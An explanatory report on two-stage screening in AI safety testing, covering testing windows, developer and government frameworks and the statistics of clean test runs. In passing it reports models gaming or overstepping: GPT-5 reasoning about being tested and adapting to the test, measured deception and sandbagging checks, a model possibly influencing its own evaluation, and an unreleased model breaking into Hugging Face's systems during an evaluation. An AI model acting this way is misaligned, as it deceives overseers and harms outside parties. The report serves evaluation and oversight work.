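# Two-stage screening in AI safety testing when time is short

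## What is two-stage screening, and why do AI safety testers need it?

Two-stage screening is a way to look for many possible problems in little time. Testers run a quick, cheap test on everything, then a slow, expensive test only where the quick one raised concern. Medicine has used this method for decades. AI safety testers need it because they often have only days to try to find out whether a new model is dangerous before a company releases it. These testers are the company's own staff and sometimes invited outsiders.

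A harm category is one kind of danger a model might pose, such as helping someone write malware, helping someone grow a virus, or quietly sabotaging its users' work. Suppose a tester has two weeks to cover a dozen harm categories. Good tests exist for many of them, but each takes days and often a group of specialists, so the tester can't run them all. The tester can examine a few categories properly and report nothing on the others, examine all of them badly, or test every category briefly and use the results to decide where to spend the remaining days. The last option is two-stage screening. Its brief first pass is called the sweep, and the proper examination of one category is called the deep test.

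### Why deep tests cannot cover everything

A sweep consists mostly of automated tests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the most common kind, the benchmark, as a fixed set of questions with set criteria for marking the answers. Software can put thousands of these questions to a model without anyone present. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, a document describing the model and its tests, reports a "final automated eval sweep" on the model it launched in February 2025.

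Deep tests usually need people. Two common forms are red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of a model or break its safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an idea of the effort involved. In one uplift study, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs were split into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows, and several expert graders marked them. This work addressed one question within one harm category, and the three days don't include recruiting or marking.

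Cutting such a study short probably changes its result. Anthropic ran another trial in which experts worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. The groups using Claude Opus 4 had two days and scored 0.50 on average, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and scored 0.61. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the difference. Because its red teaming and uplift trials take so long, Anthropic also ran them on an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) and relied on automated scores to argue that the checkpoint was about as capable as the released model.

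Automated tests can be slow too. MLE-bench, one of the tests in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 system card, gives the model 24 hours for each data-science competition, and up to 100 hours in some experiments.

### The vocabulary, from medical screening

Most of the terms come from medicine, so breast cancer screening is a useful example. Mammograms are cheap enough to offer to every woman in an age group. Biopsies are too expensive for that, so doctors take one only when the mammogram looks suspicious.

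Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 100 of them have cancer. That 1% is the base rate, the share of bad cases before any testing. If the mammogram flags 75 of the 100 cancers, its sensitivity is 75%, and the 25 it passes are misses. If it also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy women, its false-alarm rate is 10%. Doctors then do 1,065 biopsies and find cancer in at most 75 of them, about 7%. The percentage is this low, even though the mammogram isn't a terrible test, because a tenth of the healthy women is still far more than all the women with cancer.

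The two errors have different consequences. A false alarm leads to a biopsy, which corrects the mistake, but after a miss nobody looks again, at least not in this round. Similarly, when testers screen an AI model, a false alarm in the sweep uses up days of expert time, while a miss leaves a dangerous category with a clean result. A category that goes on to deep testing is "referred", and one that passes without it is "cleared".

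Testers also need a rule, called the trigger, for how suspicious a result must look before it leads to a deep test. They set the trigger before the sweep runs, because otherwise they might be tempted to choose one that makes the deep tests fit the schedule. Crossing the trigger means only that the category deserves a closer look, not that the model has reached the capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

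The analogy fails at the biopsy, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, whereas nobody tests a model for biological risk by carrying out a biological attack. CSET notes that safety evaluations measure imperfect proxies for the risk, such as whether a model can supply relevant information. So no one can directly observe the "truly dangerous" cases in the definition of a sweep's sensitivity. Testers use the results of the deep test instead, which are sometimes a poor substitute.

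METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, ran into this problem in June 2026. Its main measure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered neither figure robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

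### What gets screened, and what for

Figures about screening are easy to misread unless the reader knows what is being counted. A developer may screen models to decide whether a new one differs enough from the last to need a full round of tests. A tester deciding how to divide a week of testing screens harm categories. Within a single test, someone may screen individual prompts and responses.

METR did the last of these with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's system card, an automated monitor checked 789 of METR's test runs for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no clear evidence of it. People then read transcripts and noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test.

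An error rate for one of these units doesn't apply to another. A judge (the human or automated grader that labels each response safe or unsafe) could catch 95% of unsafe responses while the sweep as a whole misses half of the dangerous categories, because none of the prompts tested the relevant skills.

What the tester is looking for also matters. It may be a dangerous ability, which is what the model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out. It may be a harmful tendency, which is what the model does when it has a choice. Or it may be a failing safeguard, such as a refusal or filter that doesn't stop a user who asks for something harmful.

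These can give opposite results on the same task. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, tried GPT-5 on tasks that included designing fragments of viral DNA. The version with safeguards refused every prompt. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained tendency to refuse, scored 0.975 out of 1 on the fragment task. A sweep for dangerous ability that used the safeguarded model would have recorded only zeros and cleared the category, even though the zeros reflected the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

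Safeguards need their own test for the same reason. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio ran that test only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations.

Tendencies are harder to quantify. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran GPT-5 on more than 4,600 samples and found deceptive actions in roughly 4% of them, compared with 8% for the earlier model o3. Apollo designed the situations to elicit deception, so the 4% figure is useful mainly for comparing models and doesn't predict how often GPT-5 would deceive in ordinary use.

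### How many days testers get

Developers and testers have published enough dates to show what "a few days" means in practice. Some come from the system cards and SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5. Others come from a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, so those rows are a little less trustworthy. Two of the testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies. The working-day figures count weekdays.

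| Model and release | Tester | Window | Working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | about 15 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | about 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Anthropic |
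| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | about 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (April 2 to 9) | 6 | SecureBio |

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure as often necessary for substantially novel systems. Every testing window in the table is shorter, with the possible exception of GPT-5's. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before release, which is 20 business days on a generous count. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended minimum.

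The rows in the table may not be typical, because many outside tests have no published duration. Each window is also an upper limit on testing time, since it includes setup and debugging.

What testers did with the time is more telling than the totals. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 on what the card calls "quick experiments", using an earlier checkpoint and some of OpenAI's internal results. UK AISI used its three days on a single question, whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instance, and it noted that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and no other route to harm. Three days, then, bought a partial answer in one category. (Apollo Research, which also had early access, declined to give a formal assessment at all.)

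SecureBio spread its effort more widely within biology. In eight days it ran four knowledge benchmarks, a refusal benchmark and two sets of agent tasks on GPT-5.5. Three experts also spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards withstand a determined user, and says it is uncertain whether they would.

Developers have access to the model for longer than any outsider, but they also run short of time. Anthropic left out 3 of the 40 challenges in a public cybersecurity benchmark, citing infrastructure and timing. It also used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to debug the software used to test it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence its own evaluation this way, but did not think Opus 4.6 had done so.

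By July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. That time had also become less useful. Researchers often share one access point to the model with other testers and soon hit its cap on requests, so they can't run large evaluations. This is a particular problem for a sweep, which is fast only if the tester can send thousands of prompts in a day or two. Under a tight cap, a sweep may take up most of the testing window.

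Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that these problems arise because companies choose whether to let testers in, so "you have to stay on their good side."

A company can also withhold a model from a tester. Later in 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK testing before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although UK AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. However, METR tested the Claude 5.1 generation for Anthropic, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators.

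Longer testing windows would only partly solve the problem. METR pointed out after its GPT-5 work that, had it found a serious risk, the best moment to act would already have passed, because the dangers it was looking for can arise while a company uses the model internally or if someone steals it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concludes that outside testing should happen during training. That would ease the rush before release, but a model in training keeps changing, and testers would have more checkpoints to get through, so they would still have to choose what to examine closely.

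### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a tester has ten working days to test 12 harm categories. Three of the categories are dangerous, but the tester doesn't know which ones or how many. A deep test takes two days per category and detects 90% of the dangerous categories it examines. The tester can run only one deep test at a time.

Deep tests on all 12 categories would take 24 days. In ten days, the team can test only five. If it picks them at random, it will test an average of 1.25 of the three dangerous categories. The other seven categories won't be tested at all.

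Now add a sweep. It takes two days, covers all 12 categories, and flags 75% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The eight remaining days are enough for four deep tests. On average the sweep refers:

3 × 0.75 + 9 × 0.10 = 2.25 + 0.90 = 3.15 categories.

That usually fits into the four places, though an unlucky sweep will refer more categories than the team has time to test. The team gives up one deep test to make time for the sweep, but the sweep leads it to 2.25 of the three dangerous categories on average, compared with 1.25 if it had chosen at random.

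The sweep has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the imaginary mammogram, but about 71% of the categories it refers are dangerous (2.25 out of 3.15), while only 7% of the women the mammogram sent for a biopsy had cancer. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, which is 25% for the sweep and was 1% for the mammogram. If only one of the 12 categories were dangerous, the same sweep would refer 1.85 categories on average, and about 41% of those would be dangerous.

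The drawback is that the sweep clears the other 0.75 dangerous categories, on average, so no expert examines them. A real tester is worse off than the one in the example because they also don't know the 75% and 10% figures.

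## Where do developers and governments already screen in two stages?

OpenAI has a two-stage screen in its main safety policy, and Anthropic had one until it rewrote its policy in 2026. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the US government have similar rules. None of them states a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate for its first stage, so outsiders cannot repeat the worked example's calculation for a real scheme. They can still compare what the first stage measures, which result leads to the second stage, what the second stage contains, and who decides.

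The schemes differ in what they screen. OpenAI checks each new model for a few categories of harm, then decides which categories need a closer look. Under its old rule, Anthropic screened each model as a whole, so a model that passed the first stage skipped the thorough tests in every category.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for severe harm, in December 2023. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests with "periodic deeper dives" to check that the automated tests are right. OpenAI gave its release schedule as a reason for having both, since it was releasing better models "more often than ever" and wanted automated tests that could keep pace.

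The screen covers three harm categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has a lower capability threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if it creates a danger with no real precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

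OpenAI committed to running this screen on only three categories, though it tests for many other harms before a release. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate research list, along with sandbagging and a few other abilities that it thought it couldn't yet measure well or that pose no direct danger by themselves. It dropped persuasion from the framework and deals with it through its usage rules.

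Before any testing starts, someone has to decide whether a model needs it. OpenAI's testing covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use them. It also covers minor updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The rule for updates is a bit circular, because someone has to measure the increase before they can call it unexpected. Presumably the ordinary benchmarks run on every release would show the increase.

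In the first stage, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI says it wants the tests to have high recall (another word for sensitivity) and high precision (the share of flagged cases that really are dangerous, which was 7% in the mammogram example). It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

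Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has reached a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. If no score crossed its indicative threshold, the committee can instead conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action. If the committee thinks it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive.

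A high score therefore gives the committee a reason to consider deep testing but doesn't require it. The committee may instead go straight to safeguards, as a doctor might treat a patient without waiting for the biopsy. That can be a good choice when time is short. A deep test is useful mainly because it might show that the safeguards are unnecessary, so a company willing to apply them anyway can skip the test.

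A deep dive may include red teaming by experts, laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or anything else the committee requests. OpenAI set no minimum length or number of experts, and no standard for how convincing the evidence has to be. It promised to involve outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

The committee also only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the committee. The company's leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review a decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it.

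In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, partly agreed. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that the parts on safeguards don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". His objection seems to apply to the deep dives too, because Version 2 is fairly clear about who does what and in which order but leaves open how much testing is enough.

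### Astra: the screen in use

The process produced its most serious finding so far in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations together with expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

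A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The stages were less separate in practice than on paper, because experts had already contributed to the first finding. OpenAI also acted on that finding before it finished testing. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model.

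The deeper testing took until September 1. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

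Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran its commands on the computer itself once someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. These results were much closer to the definition of Critical than any result on the original benchmark could have been, because that benchmark used flaws that were already public.

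OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion on a single harm category, and it released the model two days later. The 25 days were longer than any outside testing window in the earlier table, although OpenAI spent much of that time on safeguards rather than tests.

The episode also shows how much discretion the written rules leave. Under version 2, OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It didn't halt Astra completely. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI then declared in a single announcement that Astra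 was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company therefore never officially considered Astra both Critical and inadequately safeguarded, which is the situation the rule was written for.

Some of those pauses had a second cause. Shortly before the Astra finding, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The framework's standard screen happens before release, though OpenAI can choose to apply the framework earlier, to a checkpoint during development, if its forecasts justify that. In this case, the testing itself led to the harm. METR had warned that models could cause harm while still inside a company.

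OpenAI has since added an earlier stage of screening. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI also planned to recommend security controls to outside testers who run the riskier evaluations. Those controls seem necessary after the Hugging Face incident, but setting them up will probably take some of the already limited time for testing.

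### A faster screen for individual actions

The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to expand a screen that checks what a model does, moment by moment, during training and testing.

The first stage is a set of detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

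Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is stricter than the framework's rule for whole models, which sends an uncertain result to a committee that may ask for more evidence. OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms here because pausing one training job for an afternoon is far less disruptive than delaying a release.

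### Is version 2 still in force?

OpenAI apparently still uses its Preparedness Framework, though it has said it will change the framework. On May 28, 2026, the company published a second document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

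OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* has much the same two stages. OpenAI first runs automated tests with levels set in advance, then considers other evidence, such as expert red teaming. But the company is more explicit about how to read the first stage. A low score on some of its tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score doesn't establish that it has. This is how a screening test should work if misses are the main worry, because accepting false alarms lets its designers put more trust in a clean result. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out.

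The legal document also has a wider scope. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's, and it includes loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing before it. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time, but it means readers can learn very little about manipulation risk from a clean set of pre-release results.

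Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were nearing or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. In its own post that day, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. In September, it still used the framework's Critical threshold to classify Astra. OpenAI's November 18 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, goes through safety measures for research, internal use and public release in turn, which may hint at how the next version of the framework will look. OpenAI does not appear to have published that version by early December 2026.

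### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect in May of that year and divided testing into a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. The preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, not whether it was dangerous. Anthropic publicly defined this trigger in two ways, and meeting either definition was enough.

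One was a fourfold rise in effective compute. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a new model does as well on the relevant tests as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold, even if the developer found a better way to train and used no extra hardware.

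The other was time, with a comprehensive assessment due once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it could not measure these improvements directly. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If none of these conditions applied, no further testing was necessary.

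The choice of baseline was sensible. Suppose that a company releases a series of models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If it compared each model only with its predecessor, it would never reach a factor of four. Anthropic compared each one with the last model that it had fully assessed, so the increases multiply:

- after three releases, 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4, which is below the trigger
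- after four releases, 3.4 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1, which is above it.

This stops a developer from getting past the trigger in small steps, but it doesn't help if the full assessment of the baseline model was wrong.

Anthropic called effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept. It planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted mixture of tests in areas such as coding and science, so a large jump in one dangerous skill could go unnoticed if the average rose only modestly.

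The wording also left a gap, because Anthropic promised to "routinely test" its models but did not define "routinely", which might have meant every release or every few months. Anthropic stated how large an improvement had to be to trigger the second stage, but not how often it would check for one. The six-month rule limited this problem because it depended on elapsed time and would have applied even if nobody had done a preliminary assessment.

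The comprehensive assessment required Anthropic to identify the most likely and most serious ways people could misuse the model, and to explain why it hadn't overlooked an important one. Anthropic then had to find strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, by testing a version without safety training and with the sort of tools a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast, at least informally, how much the results might improve before the next round. All this would ideally take about a month, several times longer than most outside testers get.

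If the evidence wasn't good enough, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the capability threshold. It would then apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level up. Anthropic expected this to happen, and noted that there might be a long period in which it couldn't rule out the danger even though a model wasn't demonstrably close to a threshold. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, can weigh an unclear result however it likes.

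For AI research, Anthropic had a second, simpler screen. It first tested whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would clear a model that failed, since it was unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, and would test for the full threshold only if a model passed. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic could test for them before or after release.

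The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before a release went ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the fourfold rule. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The distinction between preliminary and comprehensive assessments now appears only in that version's list of past changes.

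Anthropic's central document is now the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, not with every release. Each report covers all the models the company offers to the public on a given date, and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. For each model, Anthropic describes the safeguards, the remaining danger, and the evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves.

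Anthropic still has something like a trigger for the time between reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models. Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly" in either case, or say which tests should inform the judgement or how soon after training someone has to make it. The required analysis might rest on weeks of new expert testing or on a few automated scores.

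Anthropic had already stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, before the rewrite, because these could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had taken up time its teams could have spent improving the tests.

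The second reason is a good one, and it applies to anyone tempted to fix a crowded schedule by testing more often. The first is harder to assess. Tests do go out of date quickly, as ExploitBench did with Astra, but a company can replace its tests and still specify how large an improvement calls for a closer look, as the fourfold rule did.

The new policy has some advantages over the old one. Under version 2.2, a model that passed the preliminary assessment needed no further testing until something changed, whereas a Risk Report must cover every public model. Anthropic must also discuss any cases in which it deployed a risky internal model between reports, and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The new policy also gives outside reviewers a formal role for the first time. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion of it.

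That review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It is also required whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may arrive about five weeks after the board sees the report. Anthropic says it would like to finish the review earlier. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if the argument depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky.

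Anthropic's policy still has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a result like Astra's, which led to the highest rating in OpenAI's framework, would not match any line in Anthropic's table. Anthropic could respond to it in other ways.

### Google DeepMind, the European Union and the United States

Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests, each with an alert threshold below the level of ability that it considers dangerous. The company tries to set each threshold low enough that a model will cross it before any model could reach the dangerous level between two rounds of testing. When a model crosses a threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a plan. OpenAI's indicative thresholds differ slightly because they mark the point at which a model may already have reached a dangerous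 level.

The European Union's Code of Practice also includes lighter and heavier testing. Developers who sign it run quick tests, which may be automated, at points they choose during a model's life, such as after a certain time or amount of training. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the European market. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment, they can skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders. The comparison with the older model then serves as a first stage, and any mistake in the older assessment carries over to the new model.

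In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 makes a classified cybersecurity benchmark the first stage. The benchmark determines which models are "covered", and a covered model may then get up to 30 days of federal testing, which would be longer than any window in the earlier table. But the second stage is voluntary, so the order doesn't guarantee that the government can further test the models that concern it most.

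Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train on its questions, so the government should have less trouble with contamination than OpenAI had with ExploitBench. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the trigger is set correctly. A more basic problem is that using one cybersecurity test to decide which models are covered would leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at virology.

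### How the schemes compare

The table compares the three company schemes whose rules are the most detailed.

| Scheme | Is the trigger public? | Is the second stage compulsory? | Do cleared models get deep tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The framework gives no scores | No, the Safety Advisory Group chooses | "Periodic" deep dives, with no schedule |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Yes, fourfold effective compute or six months | Yes | In effect, once six months had passed |
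| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Only in words ("significantly more capable") | Yes, but as a published analysis | Reports cover every public model, with no set depth of testing |

On paper, Anthropic's version 2.2 was the strictest of the three. An outsider with enough information about Anthropic's models could have worked out when a comprehensive assessment was due and complained if there wasn't one. Outsiders can't do this with the other two, because OpenAI leaves the decision to a committee and Anthropic now relies on its own view of what is significant. They can check even less under the US order, because its trigger is secret and its second stage is voluntary.

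Strict rules don't guarantee good testing. OpenAI's flexible process caught Astra and led the company to slow down before it was sure. A fixed rule based on overall improvement might have done the same, or it might have measured the wrong thing. It's hard to tell from one case, particularly since Astra solved every task in the benchmark and would have been hard to overlook. A model just under the threshold would test the process much better, but the public is unlikely to hear about one, because developers normally take no further action and make no announcement when they clear a model in a category.

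This makes the last column of the table the most important one for judging the sweep. To find out how many dangerous cases a first stage misses, someone has to run the second stage on cases that passed. OpenAI's periodic deep dives could do this, since their stated purpose is to validate the automated tests, but OpenAI hasn't committed to including categories that the tests cleared. Anthropic's six-month rule came closer. It was meant to account for better elicitation, but it would also have sent models that had passed the first stage to a full assessment.

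## How much can a few tests per harm category show?

Only deep tests on cleared categories can show how many dangerous categories a sweep misses, but a tester can calculate part of the risk beforehand. Suppose a sweep gives a model 100 prompts in each harm category. If all 100 responses in a category are safe, the tester can rule out a model that often fails on such prompts, but not one that fails once in a thousand responses. That failure rate may matter a great deal for a product with millions of users.

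### What a clean run rules out

Call the failure rate p. This is the probability that one response to a test prompt is unsafe, so the chance of a safe response is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of n safe responses in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of answering 100 prompts without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 90%, although that rate means about 1,000 unsafe responses in a million uses of the kind tested.

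A tester with a clean run has the reverse problem, because they know the result and want to know how high the failure rate could be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

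p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 clean responses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. The rule gives a slightly high bound for small samples, so the first two rows of the table use the exact formula.

| Clean responses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
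|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 5% |

Halving the bound takes twice as many tests. To get it down to 0.1% in each of 12 categories, a tester would need 36,000 responses, which could be impossible under the request caps that some outside testers face. Pooling the categories doesn't solve this. A sweep with 100 clean responses in each of 12 categories has an overall bound of 0.25%, but the bound for each category is still 3%. If the failure rate were 1% in all 12, four or five of them would probably come out clean by luck.

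The bound means that a model with a failure rate of 3% or more would produce a run this clean at most 5% of the time. This isn't the same as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3%, because the share of models with clean runs that are above 3% also depends on the base rate, as it did with the mammograms.

The bound is also only an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. A trial of 300 people gives a bound of 1% for every unseen side effect, even one that the drug never causes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the more basic question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to an AI test,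 where a clean run might only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough to bring out the behaviour.

### Similar prompts fail together

The formula assumes that tests are independent, but in practice they rarely are. Testers often write a few questions and then vary them, or ask an AI model to produce many prompts from one description. If a model handles one of these prompts badly, it will probably handle similar ones badly too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) found that models were more likely to fail on prompts similar to known failures.

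Suppose the 100 prompts are really ten questions, each in ten versions. If all the versions of a question always succeed or fail together, the tester has run ten tests, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for the number of independent tests that a clustered sample is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

m is the number of prompts in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 15%.

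A clean run contains no information about this correlation, because every prompt gave the same result. The tester has to guess the correlation from earlier models that did fail.

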